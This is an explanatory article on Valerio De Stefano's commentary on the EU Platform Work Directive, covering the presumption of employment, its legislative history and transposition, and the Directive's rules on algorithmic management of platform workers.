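# Valerio De Stefano on the EU Platform Work Directive: employment status and algorithmic management

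## The Directive and De Stefano's part in the debate

The Platform Work Directive is a European Union law on the working conditions of people who find paid work through apps and websites, such as meal couriers, ride-hailing drivers, cleaners and online freelancers. Its formal name is Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024). It helps establish whether these people are employees or self-employed, and it restricts how companies may use the software that directs their work. According to Agence Europe's *Member States’ employment and social affairs ministers finally agree on Platform Work*, the European Commission counts 28 million people in the EU who work this way and considers more than 5 million of them wrongly classified as self-employed.

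Valerio De Stefano, a labour law professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, has commented on the Directive since the day the Commission proposed it, often with Antonio Aloisi of IE University in Madrid. He supported the proposal from the start, but most of what he wrote about the draft concerns the parts he thought were too weak.

### A courier and her app

A courier who delivers restaurant meals by bicycle might accept a contract on her phone that calls her an independent contractor. She may never speak to a manager. The app sets the fee for each delivery, and she cannot bargain over it. GPS shows the company where she is, and customers rate her. If her ratings fall or she turns down too many orders, the app may offer her fewer of them or suspend her account.

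The company is a digital labour platform, which is a business that organises paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making systems. The courier is a "person performing platform work", the Directive's term for anyone who works through such a business, whatever their employment status. Legally, she is a "platform worker" only if she has an employment relationship or the law deems her to have one based on the facts.

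The difference matters financially because employees have rights to paid holiday and sick pay, and their employers contribute to social security, while the self-employed mostly pay for these themselves. Misclassification means treating someone as self-employed when the facts show an employment relationship. In Brave New Europe's *Provisional agreement struck on Platform Work Directive*, Ludovic Voet of the European Trade Union Confederation accused platforms of forcing riders, drivers, carers and cleaners into false self-employment to avoid these costs. Move EU, a lobby group that includes Uber and Bolt, replied that drivers say in "survey after survey" that they do not want to be employees, but it did not name any of the surveys.

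If a courier goes to court, the judge should start from the primacy of facts, the principle that her status depends on how she works rather than on the label in her contract. De Stefano (2022), in *The EU Commission's proposal for a Directive on Platform Work*, called the idea hardly novel. Most legal systems follow it, and it is central to a 2006 recommendation by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. He still welcomed its inclusion in the 2021 proposal, because platforms almost always write the terms and insert standard clauses declaring their workers self-employed. Under the proposal, judges were also to count the use of algorithms among the facts. The French and Spanish supreme courts had already accepted that a company can control people through technology.

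The principle establishes what the judge should look at, while a rebuttable presumption of employment settles who has to prove what. Without the presumption, the courier must prove the whole employment relationship, although the platform holds most of the data on how its app treats her. With it, she first shows certain facts that point to control by the platform, and the platform must then prove that she is genuinely self-employed. If it cannot, the court treats her as an employee. Her representatives or a national labour authority can also trigger the presumption. In Social Europe's *‘Gig’ workers in Europe* (2024), De Stefano and Aloisi stressed that the presumption does not automatically reclassify anyone. They described it as a procedural tool for finding out who is already an employee in fact.

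If the courier loses her case, she still works under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. The Directive distinguishes between automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems. Monitoring systems track or evaluate her work electronically. Decision-making systems take or support decisions that significantly affect her, such as how much to pay her, which orders to give her or whether to suspend her account. Many of the rules on these systems also protect self-employed people.

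How much the Directive helps a rider depends on the country she works in. A directive requires EU member states to achieve a result but leaves them to write the national law that does so, a step called transposition. According to a 2024 summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, member states must bring into force the laws, regulations and administrative provisions needed to comply. They may also give workers more than the Directive requires. De Stefano and Aloisi expected this stage to matter a great deal, and warned in the 2024 Social Europe article that governments close to the platforms' lobbyists could write lenient versions of the presumption.

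### The two authors

De Stefano is Italian. According to the author's note in his *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order* (2026), he was an officer at the ILO in Geneva and a research professor at KU Leuven in Belgium before he joined Osgoode Hall in 2022, where he holds the Canada Research Chair in Innovation, Law and Society. Aloisi teaches European and comparative labour law and advises institutions on the use of AI at work.

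Together they wrote *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* (2022), a book on artificial intelligence, platform work and labour. De Stefano cites it in his 2022 article for a point important to his whole view of the Directive, that the kind of software that manages couriers spread long ago to workplaces unrelated to platforms.

### From proposal to law

When the Commission began consulting employers and trade unions in February 2021, it raised the possibility of a third status between employee and self-employed. The Commission dropped the idea after the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Parliament opposed it, as Valente (2024) recounts in *La Direttiva 1152 del 2019 e gli indici di presunzione della subordinazione*. The proposal of 9 December 2021 kept the two existing categories and added a presumption to help classify people.

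On 3 May 2022 Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian member of the Socialists and Democrats group and Parliament's rapporteur (the member who steers a bill through), tabled a draft report that went further. It applied the presumption to all digital labour platforms and moved the Commission's criteria for triggering the presumption to a recital, the part of an EU law that explains the rules without binding anyone. It also allowed for protecting workers outside platforms from algorithmic management.

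Her group held a public event on the proposal at the Parliament in Brussels seven weeks later, on 22 June. The programme, the S&D Group's *Regulating the Digital in Labour* (2022), lists De Stefano on the first panel with the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adam-Prassl, the courier and sociologist Herman Loos, a Spanish trade unionist, and the head of Just Eat in Spain. Maxime Cerutti, director of social affairs at the employers' federation BusinessEurope, sat on the second.

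Piero Valmassoi, an EU policy specialist, reported the discussion for the Gig Economy Project, a media network for platform workers. De Stefano called the proposal a step in the right direction but said its criteria were too narrow. He wanted to replace them with a general presumption, as in Gualmini's draft, and to give member states clear instructions on how and when a platform may rebut it, so that the presumption would work in every country. He also asked for wider rights to information and consultation on algorithms, under which workers' representatives must be informed and heard before a decision. He thought these rights should cover everyone managed by algorithms, including the self-employed.

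Cerutti criticised both the Commission's approach and Gualmini's. He complained that there was no definition of genuine self-employment and that the definition of digital labour platforms was unbalanced. He also stressed the influence of the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, and said that platforms would take part in the debate there. Valmassoi took this to mean that platforms would lobby heavily, above all governments such as France's that had already favoured independent status.

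That account gives Cerutti's conclusions without his reasons, and its author plainly sympathised with the other side. Even so, Cerutti's objection is close to one of De Stefano's. The proposal gave courts a list of signs of employment but put few limits on the evidence a platform could use to argue the opposite. De Stefano wanted stricter limits so that platforms could not evade the rules, while Cerutti wanted protection for people who really do run their own business. Not all platforms agreed with Cerutti. Patrik Bergareche of Just Eat Spain told the same meeting that employing couriers is no excuse for failing to make a profit.

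Parliament adopted its negotiating mandate on 2 February 2023. The governments first tried to agree on a common position in December 2022 and reached one on 12 June 2023, with a higher threshold for the presumption than the Commission had proposed. Talks between the two institutions opened on 11 July. They reached a provisional deal early on 13 December, after twelve hours of negotiation in the sixth round. The deal used a list of indicators close to the Commission's. The chapter on employment status took up most of that round, and the Spanish presidency of the Council called it the most difficult to negotiate when reporting to the other governments in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

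The governments then refused to confirm the deal. The law needed the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states with more than 35 per cent of the population could block it, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. Social Europe's *Platform-work directive* described a strong blocking minority early in 2024, which left Belgium, which held the presidency next, to look for a majority before the European elections in June.

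Belgium reached a new agreement with Parliament on 8 February 2024. This version dropped the common list and left each state to define the facts that indicate control and direction by a platform. It too failed among the governments in mid-February, when France and Germany, with roughly a third of the EU's population, withheld their support and Estonia and Greece completed the blocking minority. The employment ministers passed the same text on 11 March, when Estonia and Greece changed sides. Agence Europe reported that France still disagreed with the substance and wanted a presumption based on clear criteria, and that the German minister had to abstain because the Liberals in his coalition would not agree. Spain voted in favour but complained that the presumption was weak.

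The remaining steps were formal. Parliament voted on 24 April and dealt with a corrected text on 17 September, according to the Italian version of a Council note (Council of the EU, *Proposta di Direttiva del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio relativa al miglioramento*, 2024). Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) dates the adoption to 14 October 2024. The Directive was signed on 23 October and entered into force on 1 December. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to transpose it, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2029 as the deadline for a review. Some governments left the work late. The Italian government's draft decree (2026), for example, reached the Chamber of Deputies on 31 July 2026, four months before the transposition deadline.

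### De Stefano's texts on the Directive

Most of De Stefano's comments respond to a particular step in this history.

- 9 December 2021, with Aloisi. The two reacted on the day of the proposal, in Social Europe's *European Commission takes the lead in regulating platform work* (2021). They praised the Commission's boldness and regretted that the draft did nothing to secure collective bargaining for the self-employed. They also thought that consensus would come more smoothly because courts and legislatures in several countries already knew the criteria. This turned out wrong. The negotiators fought for two years over those criteria and then abandoned them.
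- Mid-2022, alone. The *Italian Labour Law e-Journal* published a themed issue on the proposal, to which De Stefano contributed his most detailed criticism of the draft. Gualmini's report was out by then, and he compared the two texts. His heading for the part on employment status includes the words "revise and resubmit", the verdict with which academic journals return a promising but unfinished manuscript.
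- 2022, in Italian, with six co-authors. *Le iniziative dell'Unione europea sul lavoro tramite piattaforme digitali* appeared in the third issue of that year's *Rivista giuridica del lavoro*. Valente lists it as an early comment on the proposal.
- 16 March 2024, with Aloisi. The ministers' vote of 11 March prompted the second Social Europe article, which judged the final text a good compromise that could have been stronger.
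- 8 September 2025, with the labour lawyer Nicola Countouris. Once the Directive was law, Countouris and De Stefano (2025), in *‘Not the Usual Gig’*, examined whom it covers.
- April 2026, alone. De Stefano revised a keynote speech of 11 December 2025 for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The paper is mainly about technology companies and democracy at work, but it proposes the Directive as a benchmark for applying EU data protection law to all workers.

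De Stefano's main texts leave a gap between the second half of 2022 and March 2024, a period that includes Parliament's mandate, the Council's position and the failed deal of December 2023. The Italian comment dates from the start of this period. *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining* (De Stefano and Taes, 2023), published in February 2023, discusses the risks of new managerial technology across the world of work. The best guide to his view of the December 2023 deal is therefore what he wrote before and after it. In 2022 he had attacked a very similar list of criteria, and in March 2024 he and Aloisi welcomed its removal.

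## The presumption of employment

The 2021 proposal presumed an employment relationship wherever a platform controlled the performance of work. A platform did so if it met at least two of five indicators:

- pay: it effectively fixes what the person earns, or caps it
- rules: it imposes binding rules on her appearance, her behaviour towards customers or the way she does the job
- supervision: it supervises her work or checks the results, including electronically
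- freedom to organise: it restricts her choice of hours, her right to refuse tasks or her use of substitutes, for example by penalising her
- other clients: it restricts her from building up her own customers or working for someone else

De Stefano and Aloisi liked this list when it came out. In the 2021 Social Europe article, they traced it to national case law, including rulings by the supreme courts of France, Germany and Spain that had reclassified platform workers as employees. They expected most work at a physical location, including domestic work, to pass the test. They argued that some online platforms would pass too, because they forbid workers to delegate tasks or deal with clients directly. These platforms also time the work and rank workers by customer ratings, so that only the best performers get more paid tasks.

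By mid-2022 De Stefano, now writing alone, thought the same list might prove "scarcely useful at best" and in some cases do harm.

### The 2022 argument and the case law

His argument rests on claims about how courts decide these cases. *Platform workers*, a review by Christina Hiessl (2022) of KU Leuven, helps to check those claims. It compares each indicator with more than 320 judgments and administrative decisions from across Europe. Almost nine in ten of the platforms involved were in delivery or ride-hailing.

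De Stefano started with the indicators on rules, supervision and freedom to organise. He wrote that any one of them is already strong evidence of employment in several European countries and may be enough to settle a case. He could hardly think of a better description of an employer's control than restricting someone's freedom to organise her work. Hiessl's review mostly supports him, since courts and authorities in every country regularly gave decisive weight to at least one of the five indicators. But supervision looks like weaker evidence than he suggested, because every platform in her review seems to have tracked or rated its workers, including household-service platforms in Denmark and Sweden whose workers the authorities or courts classed as self-employed. Some courts also wanted proof that bad ratings had consequences.

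If one indicator can nearly prove employment, requiring two may make employment status harder to establish than before. De Stefano feared that courts would demand as much proof of each indicator as they had previously demanded of employment itself. A courier would then have to prove her whole case to get only a presumption, which the platform could still rebut. He considered this reading of the proposal wrong, because the indicators were meant to amount to control in combination, so each should need less proof. Eva Kocher similarly worried in *A Timid Proposal* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that courts might start denying employment status in cases that had been clear before.

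For couriers and drivers the danger was probably small. Hiessl concluded that platforms selling a standardised service would most likely meet the test even on a very strict reading. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* points out that a court could also leave the presumption aside and apply its ordinary national test, and it treats such lists as more useless than harmful. A presumption helps only if the facts that trigger it are easier to prove than employment itself, and here both required almost the same facts.

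De Stefano expected the pay indicator to be the easiest to use in court. But in most online work, and in some offline work such as domestic services, the client often sets the price, so these workers would have to prove two of the other four indicators, which he thought would also be harder for them. This is his clearest departure from the 2021 article, which had explained how online platforms would meet those same indicators.

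The household cases support his point about pay. According to Hiessl, cleaners and handymen often set their own fees, which was one reason they were found to be self-employed in the Danish and Swedish decisions. In Norway they counted as employees of the household. Only the Amsterdam appeal court, in its ruling on Helpling, treated such a platform as an employer. Her review has much less on purely online work. The microtask rulings she discusses concern jobs like mystery shopping, which require visiting a shop. She did think a broad reading of the five indicators would cover even those platforms.

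De Stefano also thought that platforms would find it hard to escape the pay indicator by rewriting their contracts. But a platform can also change how pay is set. After Spain introduced a presumption of employment for delivery riders, Glovo, the largest delivery platform in the country, let its riders set their own prices and did not employ them.

His last objection was to how platforms could rebut the presumption, and the case law supports this objection best. Under the proposal, a platform could rebut the presumption by showing that the relationship was not employment as national law defines it. In a country with a narrow definition, the platform could rely on that definition. De Stefano wanted the Directive itself to set stricter conditions for rebuttal. Otherwise, he argued, the presumption would work only in countries that hardly needed it, because their courts and legislators had already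 adapted their criteria to platform work.

This happened in a Belgian case about Deliveroo in December 2021. A presumption applied, but the court used a comparatively conservative definition of an employee and the couriers lost. One ruling is weak evidence, and Hiessl notes that Belgian law puts unusual weight on what the parties intended. She found other obstacles in Austria and Ireland, where employees normally have an obligation to work. A courier who can log off at will may not have that obligation.

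Hiessl's review also identifies a problem that De Stefano did not raise. In the overwhelming majority of decisions, the platform and the worker agreed on the important facts but disagreed about their legal meaning. Shifting the burden of proof changes little in such a dispute. California's "ABC test" works differently because it changes what the company must prove. To rebut the presumption, the company must show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs an independent trade. Hiessl points out that the last two conditions are foreign to European definitions of an employee, so the EU could not easily have copied them.

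### Two workers under four versions

Two examples help show how the competing texts differ. A courier can prove only that her platform caps her pay and penalises her for refusing jobs. A data tagger labels images online for clients who set the price of each task. She can prove that her platform times her work and forbids her to pass tasks to anyone else.

| Version | What triggers the presumption | Courier | Data tagger |
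|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Two of five indicators | Yes: pay and freedom to organise | Probably: supervision and freedom to organise |
| Parliament, 2023 | Working through a digital labour platform | Yes | Yes |
| Council, 2023 | Three of seven criteria | No, she has only two | No, she has only two |
| Article 5, 2024 | Facts indicating direction and control under national law | Very likely | Depends on the country |

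The Council of the EU reached seven criteria by splitting the one on freedom to organise work into three: choosing hours, refusing tasks and using substitutes. This could help a courier whose platform restricted both her hours and her refusals, because she would now meet two criteria instead of one. But the Council also raised the threshold to three and dropped checks on the quality of results from the supervision criterion. The courier would therefore need to show another form of control, such as GPS tracking. For the tagger, it might be a ban on dealing with clients directly.

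The Council's text did address one of De Stefano's fears. It explicitly allowed courts to find an employment relationship regardless of how many criteria the worker met, so a worker who failed the test could still have tried to prove employment in the ordinary way.

Under Parliament's version, neither woman has to prove any indicator. Kocher thought this justified because the law covers only platforms that organise work, and these already resemble employers. Parliament's final position also set criteria for the rebuttal. Gualmini's draft, which De Stefano had criticised, had not meaningfully done so. Kocher still found the criteria too weak. She wanted platforms to prove strong signs of real self-employment, not merely that signs of employment were missing.

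Article 5 does not set a number of indicators that must be met. The courier's penalties fit it well, since the recitals list punitive measures among the ways a platform can exert direction and control. The recitals also mention tagging as an example of platform work. The tagger no longer has to satisfy a pay indicator, but she must persuade a national court that timing her work and forbidding substitutes indicate control in that country.

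In all four versions, the platform may then try to rebut the presumption. If national law requires an obligation to work for employment status, a tagger who can stop whenever she likes could still lose. The courier could reply that her platform punishes her for turning down jobs.

### The 2024 verdict and Article 5

In the 2024 Social Europe article, De Stefano and Aloisi ranked the final presumption below Parliament's version but above those of the Commission and the Council. They argued that an open test of "control and direction" would stay useful longer than a fixed list and be harder for platforms to game. The drawback was that the EU would have no standard set of criteria.

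Hiessl's review gives some support to the argument about gaming. Platforms turned compulsory rules on clothing or routes into voluntary guidelines, then used the change as a reason to ignore rulings on their old terms. Deliveroo replaced booked shifts with free log-in. The two courts that commented on that change, one Dutch and one Belgian, both thought it made no difference. The Dutch court considered Deliveroo an employer before and after the change, while the Belgian court did not consider it one at either time. So an open test can stop a platform from escaping employer status through a small change to its app, but the result still depends on the country.

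The adopted version of Article 5 meets several of De Stefano's demands from 2022. It drops the list of criteria, which removes the risk that strong evidence of employment would count as only one of the two required items. Member states must make the presumption effective and may not let it increase what workers have to prove. A platform that disputes the presumption carries the burden of proof. Even if the platform succeeds, the worker can invoke the presumption again on appeal or in later court proceedings, as far as national procedure allows.

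The directive did not meet the demand for a stricter rebuttal. A platform can still rebut the presumption by proving that the relationship is not employment as the country concerned defines it, although Article 5 also refers to the case law of the Court of Justice. De Stefano had seen some hope in that court, the EU's highest, because it usually defines workers more broadly than many states do, though he thought its Yodel decision handled platform work badly. The reference to its case law could help judges justify a broader definition, but Article 5 does not require them to override a narrow national one.

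The presumption covers only the period from 2 December 2026, even for older contracts, and states need not apply it in tax, criminal or social security proceedings. The social security exception could be expensive for public budgets. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

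### The case for a weaker presumption

The Council's 2023 text shows why governments wanted a narrower presumption. A platform would not have met a criterion merely by obeying the law or a collective agreement. Labour inspectors could have set the presumption aside when someone was plainly not an employee. A worker who preferred to be self-employed could have rebutted it herself, and the platform would have had to give her the relevant information. These provisions would have protected people who really do run their own business, as Cerutti of BusinessEurope had asked in 2022.

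France, which wanted clear criteria, voted against the February 2024 compromise (Eunews, 2024). Clear criteria let a company check in advance whether the law is likely to treat it as an employer, but the company can then change its practices just enough to fall below the threshold. De Stefano's preferred solution, a general presumption with strict conditions for rebuttal, would also have been fairly predictable. It would have put the burden of doubtful cases on the platforms, including those whose workers are genuinely independent.

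Hiessl adds a reason for caution unrelated to the platforms' interests. Countries protect employees and the self-employed in very different ways, so employee status may give platform workers too little in one country and be unnecessary in another. She thought a common presumption might be as far as the EU could go without interfering in national definitions.

### What the states have done with it

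De Stefano and Aloisi had said that the Directive's success would depend on transposition, and transposition has started badly. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). Haász (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli wrote the day before the deadline that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

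The Commission responded by urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for transposing a whistle-blower directive late.

A late law may still be a good one, so the delays say little about what workers will eventually get. Presumptions that some states had before the deadline say more. The Wolters Kluwer commentary describes several of them:

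- Belgium has eight criteria for platforms. A worker needs three of them, or two of the last five.
- Portugal has six criteria and requires two.
- Spain uses the general ideas of organisation, direction and control, but only for delivery platforms.
- Greece presumes that platform workers are self-employed if their contracts give them certain freedoms.

The Belgian and Portuguese laws look much like the list that De Stefano attacked in 2022. Commentators disagree about whether states may keep such lists. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the lists have a decent chance of formally satisfying Article 5 even if they help little in practice, but it is doubtful that they are effective enough to comply. A contributor to Social Europe argued that no state may require three, four or five criteria to be met, because France and the platform lobbies would not have fought the final text if it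 had allowed that. This argument rests on a guess about their motives. Article 5 itself provides a stronger argument, because it requires the presumption to be effective. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide what that means.

Greece has more to change. Its criteria closely follow the Yodel decision, and the commentary considers a presumption of self-employment incompatible with the Directive, even one that platforms would find hard to use. Simits (2026) reported in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform* that in October 2026 the government was still preparing a new law and fourteen delivery unions had asked for stronger protection. In Spain the main question is how far to extend the existing rule. The law firm Littler expects more scrutiny of ride-hailing, home services and other platforms outside delivery.

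These differences support De Stefano and Aloisi's warning about leaving the criteria to national governments. They could matter most for someone like the data tagger, because an online platform can choose where it finds its workers. The Wolters Kluwer commentary warns that such platforms might favour countries with a weak presumption.

### Subcontracting

A platform can also avoid the presumption by using a subcontractor that contracts with the couriers, although the platform's app may still direct their work. By 2022, after the riders' law took effect in Spain, Uber Eats was using subcontractors there, and Deliveroo and Gorillas had left the market. Hiessl named Just Eat as the only notable platform in Spain that hired its couriers as employees.

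De Stefano and Aloisi expected more of this, and in 2024 they named intermediaries and undeclared work as likely ways to avoid the rules. Intermediaries could serve this purpose because Article 5 presumes employment in the contractual relationship between a platform and a worker, and a subcontractor's courier may have no contract with the platform. Even a courier who is openly employed by the subcontractor may have trouble getting paid if the subcontractor goes bankrupt or disappears.

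Article 3 of the Directive is meant to close this gap. People who work through intermediaries must get the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform directly. States must set up mechanisms for this, including joint and several liability "where appropriate", which would let a courier claim all of an unpaid wage from either company. The Council of the EU's 2023 text had required only that using intermediaries not reduce protection, and had left the means to each state.

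The words "where appropriate" still give governments considerable discretion. A state that chooses a weaker mechanism could leave the courier with a claim only against the subcontractor. Platforms must at least tell the authorities and workers' representatives which intermediaries they use. When the Commission reviews the Directive in 2029, it must pay particular attention to intermediaries and to whether the presumption works.

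## The rules on algorithmic management

A courier's app assigns her orders, tracks her and counts her ratings whether or not a court considers her an employee. Chapter III of the 2021 proposal covered this software, which the Commission had not at first planned to regulate. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek (2022), in *De-gigging the labour market?*, trace how the subject came up. Algorithmic management was one of seven policy areas in the Commission's first consultation of employers and unions, and one of three main concerns in the second. Platforms and employers' organisations argued that existing EU law already guaranteed human oversight and a right to redress. The unions wanted more, including a ban on automatic suspensions and a right for workers to take their ratings to another platform.

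### What the 2021 proposal required

The text, which the Council of the European Union published, imposed five main duties on platforms:

- information: by a worker's first day, tell her which automated systems the platform uses, the main parameters behind their decisions, how much each parameter counts, and the grounds for suspending an account
- data: process only what is strictly necessary for the contract, and no data on emotions, private conversations or (with exceptions) health
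- oversight: monitor how automated decisions affect working conditions, assess health risks and avoid putting undue pressure on workers
- review: explain decisions through a human contact person, give written reasons for serious ones and answer a request for review within a week
- consultation: inform workers' representatives and hear their views before introducing or substantially changing a system

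In their 2021 Social Europe article, De Stefano and Aloisi welcomed the right to an explanation, which also covered decisions that software only supported. They thought it disproved the claim that algorithms are too opaque to explain. De Stefano, writing alone in 2022, was less impressed, and headed his discussion of the chapter "techno-determinism and glimmers of regulation".

### Emotional data

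The draft directive prohibited platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, but De Stefano read it as still allowing them to collect such data. He saw no reason to allow this, since a company is unlikely to collect it by accident, and he wanted collection banned too.

The draft's ban on processing data about workers' emotional state probably covered collection already. Article 4(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines processing as any operation performed on personal data, and collection is its first example. The European Commission's *Data protection explained* gives the same definition. A recital in the 2021 proposal tied its data protection terms to the GDPR's, and the Directive has a similar recital. A platform that records a courier's mood has therefore processed the data, even if nobody looks at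 them.

A platform might object that the lawmakers used both "process" and "collect". Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on improving working conditions in platform work* (2024) forbids platforms to "process" emotional data, and forbids them to "collect" any data while the courier is neither working nor offering to work. The verbs differ because storage is also processing, so a ban on all processing during her time off would force the platform to delete her records whenever she logged out. In 2024 De Stefano and Aloisi described the bans as limits on both collection and processing, and did not repeat De Stefano's objection.

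The Directive also prohibits platforms from inferring a worker's emotional state from other data, even something as harmless as her typing speed. Nor may they infer her ethnic origin, migration status, disability, health, trade union membership or several other characteristics. Platforms may not predict whether a worker will exercise fundamental rights such as collective bargaining, or identify her by searching a biometric database. They may still check her face against her own earlier photograph where data protection law allows it.

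But the final text leaves out the draft's general rule that platforms may process only data strictly necessary for the contract. The GDPR still requires companies to minimise the data they use, and a recital in the directive says platforms should not rely on a worker's consent, because she often cannot refuse without risking her work. Even so, the draft's rule would have given the courier a simpler argument against any new kind of tracking.

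### Discrimination

De Stefano also asked why the draft did not mention algorithmic discrimination. At least one court in the EU had already found that a platform's algorithm discriminated against its workers.

The Directive addresses much of De Stefano's concern. Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions, including on equal treatment at work, at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. The 2021 draft had required only regular monitoring. Critics on Oxford Law Blogs had called this potentially vague and noted that platforms did not have to document the results or share them with workers' representatives. The representatives now receive information on the evaluation, and workers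 and authorities can request it.

The ban on inferring personal characteristics is less useful against discrimination than it appears. An app that demotes everyone who cancels a shift at short notice may do most harm to people with a chronic illness, even if it never infers who is ill. Detecting this would require comparing results for ill and healthy workers, which requires data on their health. In *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*, Veale, Silberman and Binns (2023) listed how to evaluate the impact on workers while limiting data collection as one of the problems to solve. Article 10 leaves platforms to work out how to do both.

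### Piece-rate pay

The draft prohibited platforms from using automated systems in any manner that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health. De Stefano read this ban very broadly and concluded that it arguably covered piece-rate pay. He argued that "system" should include the policies that the technology makes possible, such as paying couriers per delivery, which works only if software counts each courier's deliveries. Piece rates encourage couriers to ignore safety rules to earn more.

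Article 12(3) of the Directive keeps the ban in almost the same words. The definition of automated decision-making systems now expressly includes the pricing of individual assignments, so it clearly covers software that sets the fee for each delivery. This helps De Stefano's argument, because he no longer needs a broad reading of "system" to include such software.

He would still have to show that the pressure is "undue", a word that implies some pressure is lawful. The relevant recital describes software that raises the pace of work and minimises gaps between tasks, but does not mention pay. Piece rates are common and much older than apps, so if lawmakers had wanted to ban them, they would probably have named them. The EU treaty article behind the Directive's labour rules excludes pay from its scope, which gives judges another reason for caution.

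A narrower version of his argument seems more convincing. If a courier gets a bonus only for completing ten deliveries in two hours, the platform is using automated counting to make her hurry, and a court could well consider that undue pressure. An ordinary fee per delivery would be harder to challenge, but Article 12 would still require the platform to assess the risk of accidents and take preventive measures. The platform could, for example, program its software to allow for time spent waiting at restaurants and red lights, a possibility that Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek mention from the Commission's preparatory work. These safety rules protect only employees, so a courier classed as self-employed would first have to establish that she is an employee.

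### Consultation and negotiation

De Stefano valued the draft's consultation rules because they applied before a system came into use. A worker's right to an explanation helps her only after the decision, and perhaps not much unless someone assists her. But the consultation rules did not give unions a right to "negotiate the algorithm", so a platform that had consulted the representatives could go ahead over their objections.

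This is still true under Article 13, though the representatives get better information. Article 9 entitles them to comprehensive details of every relevant system before the platform uses it. They may bring in an expert where they need one, and the platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. The draft set the threshold at 500.

The 2021 proposal would have required platforms to consult workers without representatives directly, but Article 14 only requires platforms to inform them. This could affect many people, since platform workers have no common workplace in which to meet and organise. Article 20 is meant to make organising easier by requiring platforms to provide private communication channels that they may not monitor. A contributor to Verfassungsblog thought the similar rule in the draft could help start unions, but had significant doubts about whether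 the consultation rules would strengthen collective rights in practice.

Article 25 comes closest to what De Stefano wanted. It requires member states to encourage collective bargaining in platform work, including through measures that help workers use their rights over algorithms. But it does not oblige any platform to negotiate or reach an agreement.

In *Regulating platform work in Europe*, Adăscăliței of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, finds it hard to see how unions could bargain meaningfully over systems that are so complex and change so often. His objection is strongest if unions have to negotiate over the code. They could instead negotiate over results, such as the minimum fee per kilometre or whether refusing an order may reduce later offers. Such an agreement would still apply after a software update. Frequent changes may be a bigger problem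 for consultation, which is required only for "substantial" changes. A platform could make many small changes without reaching that threshold.

### Monitoring as evidence of employment

Chapter III also allows platforms to monitor self-employed people, within limits. De Stefano worried that a platform might then argue that its tracking was lawful and therefore not a sign of employment. In his view, constant tracking of movements and strict monitoring of work pace are incompatible with real self-employment. He thought the draft already implied that lawful monitoring could count as evidence of employment, but he wanted this stated expressly.

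The Directive still has no such sentence. Like the draft, Article 4(2) counts the use of these systems among the facts that determine employment status. It makes no exception for systems that comply with Chapter III, so his reading remains the natural one. Lawmakers also removed a recital that could have helped platforms, under which measures required by law did not count as control over the work.

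Monitoring alone cannot prove employment. Every digital labour platform, by definition, uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems. If using them were enough, everyone working through a platform would be an employee, and the rules for the self-employed would have no purpose. Courts therefore have to look at how closely the software watches people and what happens to those who ignore it. Aloisi and Potocka-Sionek similarly argue that more automated monitoring and decision-making makes employee status more likely, and that information about the algorithms can help workers bring reclassification cases. For example, a courier could use the document that explains her app's rating system as evidence against the platform.

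### A suspended account

Suppose an employed courier's customer ratings fall and the platform suspends her account. Her country has adopted Articles 9 to 11 without adding anything.

A platform that monitors a worker's customer ratings must tell the worker so in writing, and explain why, by the first working day. The document must also list the main parameters behind automated decisions, their relative importance and the grounds for suspension. If the platform later raises its minimum rating, it must tell the worker before the change takes effect. Workers can also ask for a more detailed account of all the relevant systems. The European Parliament and Council dropped a recital in the 2021 proposal that would have let platforms withhold the detailed functioning of their algorithms and other trade secrets.

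When a worker's rating falls below the platform's minimum, software may flag her account, but under Article 10(5) a human must decide whether to suspend it. The platform must give her written reasons without undue delay, and no later than the day the suspension takes effect. It must also provide a contact person she can discuss the decision with.

Article 11 then sets two separate two-week limits. If the platform decides on the suspension on 1 March 2027 and she requests a review on 10 March, the dates are:

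- 1 March: the suspension takes effect, and she must have the written reasons
- 15 March: if the suspension infringes her rights, the platform must have corrected it by now
- 24 March: the platform must have sent a precise, substantiated written reply to her request

The deadline for correcting a decision to suspend a worker's account runs from the decision itself, while the deadline for replying to her runs from her request for a review, so the correction is due first. A platform therefore cannot safely wait for complaints before checking whether its suspensions are lawful. If it can no longer correct the decision, it must offer her adequate compensation. But Article 11 does not require the platform to restore her account during the review, so she could go weeks without income even if the platform meets every deadline.

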